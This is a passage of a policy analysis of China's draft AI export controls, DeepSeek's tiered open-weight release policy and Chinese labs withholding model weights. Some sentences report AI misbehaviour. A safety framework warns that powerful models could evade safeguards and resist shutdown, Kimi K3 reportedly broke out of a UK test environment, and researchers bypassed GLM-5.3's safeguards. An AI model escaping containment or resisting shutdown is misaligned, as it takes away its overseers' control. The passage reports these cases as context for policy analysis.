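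"Global leading capability" is much vaguer. A model has it if it ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft doesn't name a ranking body. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is popular and, if the definition is read literally, a model could also qualify because it is unusually safe.

Accounts of the draft differ on which models it covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes them as models that are trained on "important data" and are also very large or highly ranked. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treats important data as a separate ground for control.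 If the Straits Times' account is right, a model trained only on ordinary web pages might not need a licence, however large it was.

The draft also has generous exceptions. Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and APIs, which let other programs send requests to a model. The rules would not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry also promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. The draft may change little if the ministry grants those licences routinely, but if it doesn't, the next model of K3's size might never be released for download.

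It is unclear whether uploading weights to a public site would count as an export. The ministry's registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open releases. Running a covered model on overseas servers would count as an export. A Chinese company might get an automatic licence for servers it owns abroad, but Z.ai also sells its models through Amazon's cloud, on servers Amazon owns.

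Consultation closed on 15 November, and the rules were still in draft on 17 November. But one requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks the ministry wants better information before deciding what to license.

In September China's national standards committee released a third version of its AI safety framework. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, this version was the first to warn that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. In early November the country's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official at the agency wanted security measures built in during development,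 so the standards could affect a model long before its developer decides whether to publish the weights.

### What companies held back

An October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models.

Some companies have since become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August. The warnings gave those organisations time to prepare, but these steps didn't make the model safe, since Anthropic's researchers easily got past its safeguards.

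In November Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson also describe the recent Chinese models as better at defence, but they give no measurements of either change. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing material about attacks from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. Experiments with smaller models suggest that attackers may be able to restore some of what a developer removes.

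Earlier in 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6. It then published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 models but asked hosting providers for a share of their revenue. It released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models. On the day it published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), TechNode also reported that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model from the new series.

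### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek went further than the others by publishing rules for its future releases. Under the policy, approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or through its API doesn't authorise the company to publish the weights (Exame, 2026). It has to assess the release of the weights separately.

The company assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. In each area it places the model in one of three levels by comparing it with other models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises them:

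- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but is below the global frontier. DeepSeek must compare its risks with the company's red lines (the limits of acceptable risk), reduce those risks and get explicit approval. It must also consider releasing the weights in stages.
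- **L3:** The model is at or above the global frontier. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless it documents a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the filters that protect its online service. OpenAI went further in its tests of gpt-oss by training the model to be more dangerous.

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model and tests it in each area. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

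| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Best model of any kind | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24 | 20 | 35 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | 48 | 60 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 33 | 41 | L1 |

The model trails the best one in three areas, but it is capable enough at manipulating people that DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless it can document the margin. DeepSeek could still approve the model for its website, where filters might block requests for thousands of personalised scam messages. If it couldn't show a sufficient margin for the weights, it could delay their release, limit the ability or publish a different version, according to Inc. Russia. A version that scored 50 on manipulation would be at L2, so DeepSeek could publish it with its ethics committee's approval.

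A model's level can also change when other companies release new models. If Moonshot published a model that scored 30 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model would drop from L2 to L1 in that area without becoming any safer. This makes sense if marginal risk is what matters, but it allows the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about after testing gpt-oss, because each company can justify its release by pointing to the previous one.

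DeepSeek's AI risk management policy leaves the company a lot of discretion. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and international discussion, according to Actualno, and decides for itself what safety margin is enough. It only has to document that margin internally, so outsiders may never see the reasoning. The ethics committee that enforces the policy has at least seven members and may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year and could loosen it.

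The policy doesn't close any particular model, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Still, the policy is a change from July, when the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even its most powerful models would be open (AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, 2026). The strictest rules may not matter much at first, because open models were still months behind closed ones in cyber skills in 2026, so a new DeepSeek model is more likely to reach L2 than L3 in that area.

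### Safety, state control or profit

Safety concerns probably explain much of what Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek did. Removing hacking abilities earns a company no obvious revenue, and DeepSeek's models had become popular with hackers. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. Government pressure may have contributed too. Even Z.ai had already taken part in the ministry's talks when it reviewed GLM-5.3, two months before the October draft.

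The Commerce Ministry also cites safety, and the ban on tools for attacking infrastructure supports that explanation. But the licensing rules look more like an attempt to control valuable technology, because popularity and training efficiency are poor measures of danger and the same list includes solar modules and gene therapies. ChinaTalk sees the rules for frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, which Xi has linked to national security. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

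Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) found that China's leaders use technology for growth when they feel behind and reassert control when they feel strong. Limits on open-weight releases fit that pattern. Fear of dissidents using open models is a less likely motive because, as Webster points out, anyone trying to reach large numbers of people online in China already faces identity checks and surveillance.

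Commercial advantage is the simplest explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed. It has a large cloud business and can earn more when customers use Qwen on its servers. Webster thought this was why Alibaba kept the best Qwen 3.6 model closed, months before the draft. The latest flagship may be closed for the same reason, although the draft would also have made publishing it riskier. DeepSeek could gain paying customers by offering a model only through its own service, but it would need enough chips to serve them.

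### Users abroad and the claim that innovation would move overseas

Neither the draft nor DeepSeek's policy takes away weights that people already have. Foreign companies that use a Chinese model through a website or API would probably notice little change. Companies that run Chinese models on their own servers to keep their data private are most at risk. If DeepSeek offered its next model only as a service, a Brazilian hospital would have to send patient records to DeepSeek, keep using an older model or switch to another developer's model. AiF expects Russian developers who fine-tune Chinese models to have less choice, and national projects built on Qwen could face the same problem.

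Opponents of US restrictions often argue, as in the August commentary in Just Security, that such restrictions would only drive users and innovation towards China. That is less likely if China also withholds its most capable models. An American rule against publishing dangerous models would then prevent more harm.

Chinese developers also could not easily escape Beijing's rules by moving abroad. The AI startup Manus had already moved from China to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. The October draft would require an export licence for a similar sale.

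But the argument still holds against broad American restrictions. DeepSeek can still publish L1 models under its policy, and Alibaba is still releasing small models. If the United States restricted models like these, foreign developers would have good reason to choose the Chinese versions. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, sees Beijing's plans as a reason for the United States to spread its technology more widely. American developers could win over users whom Chinese companies stop supplying, but only if they publish models good enough to replace the Chinese ones.
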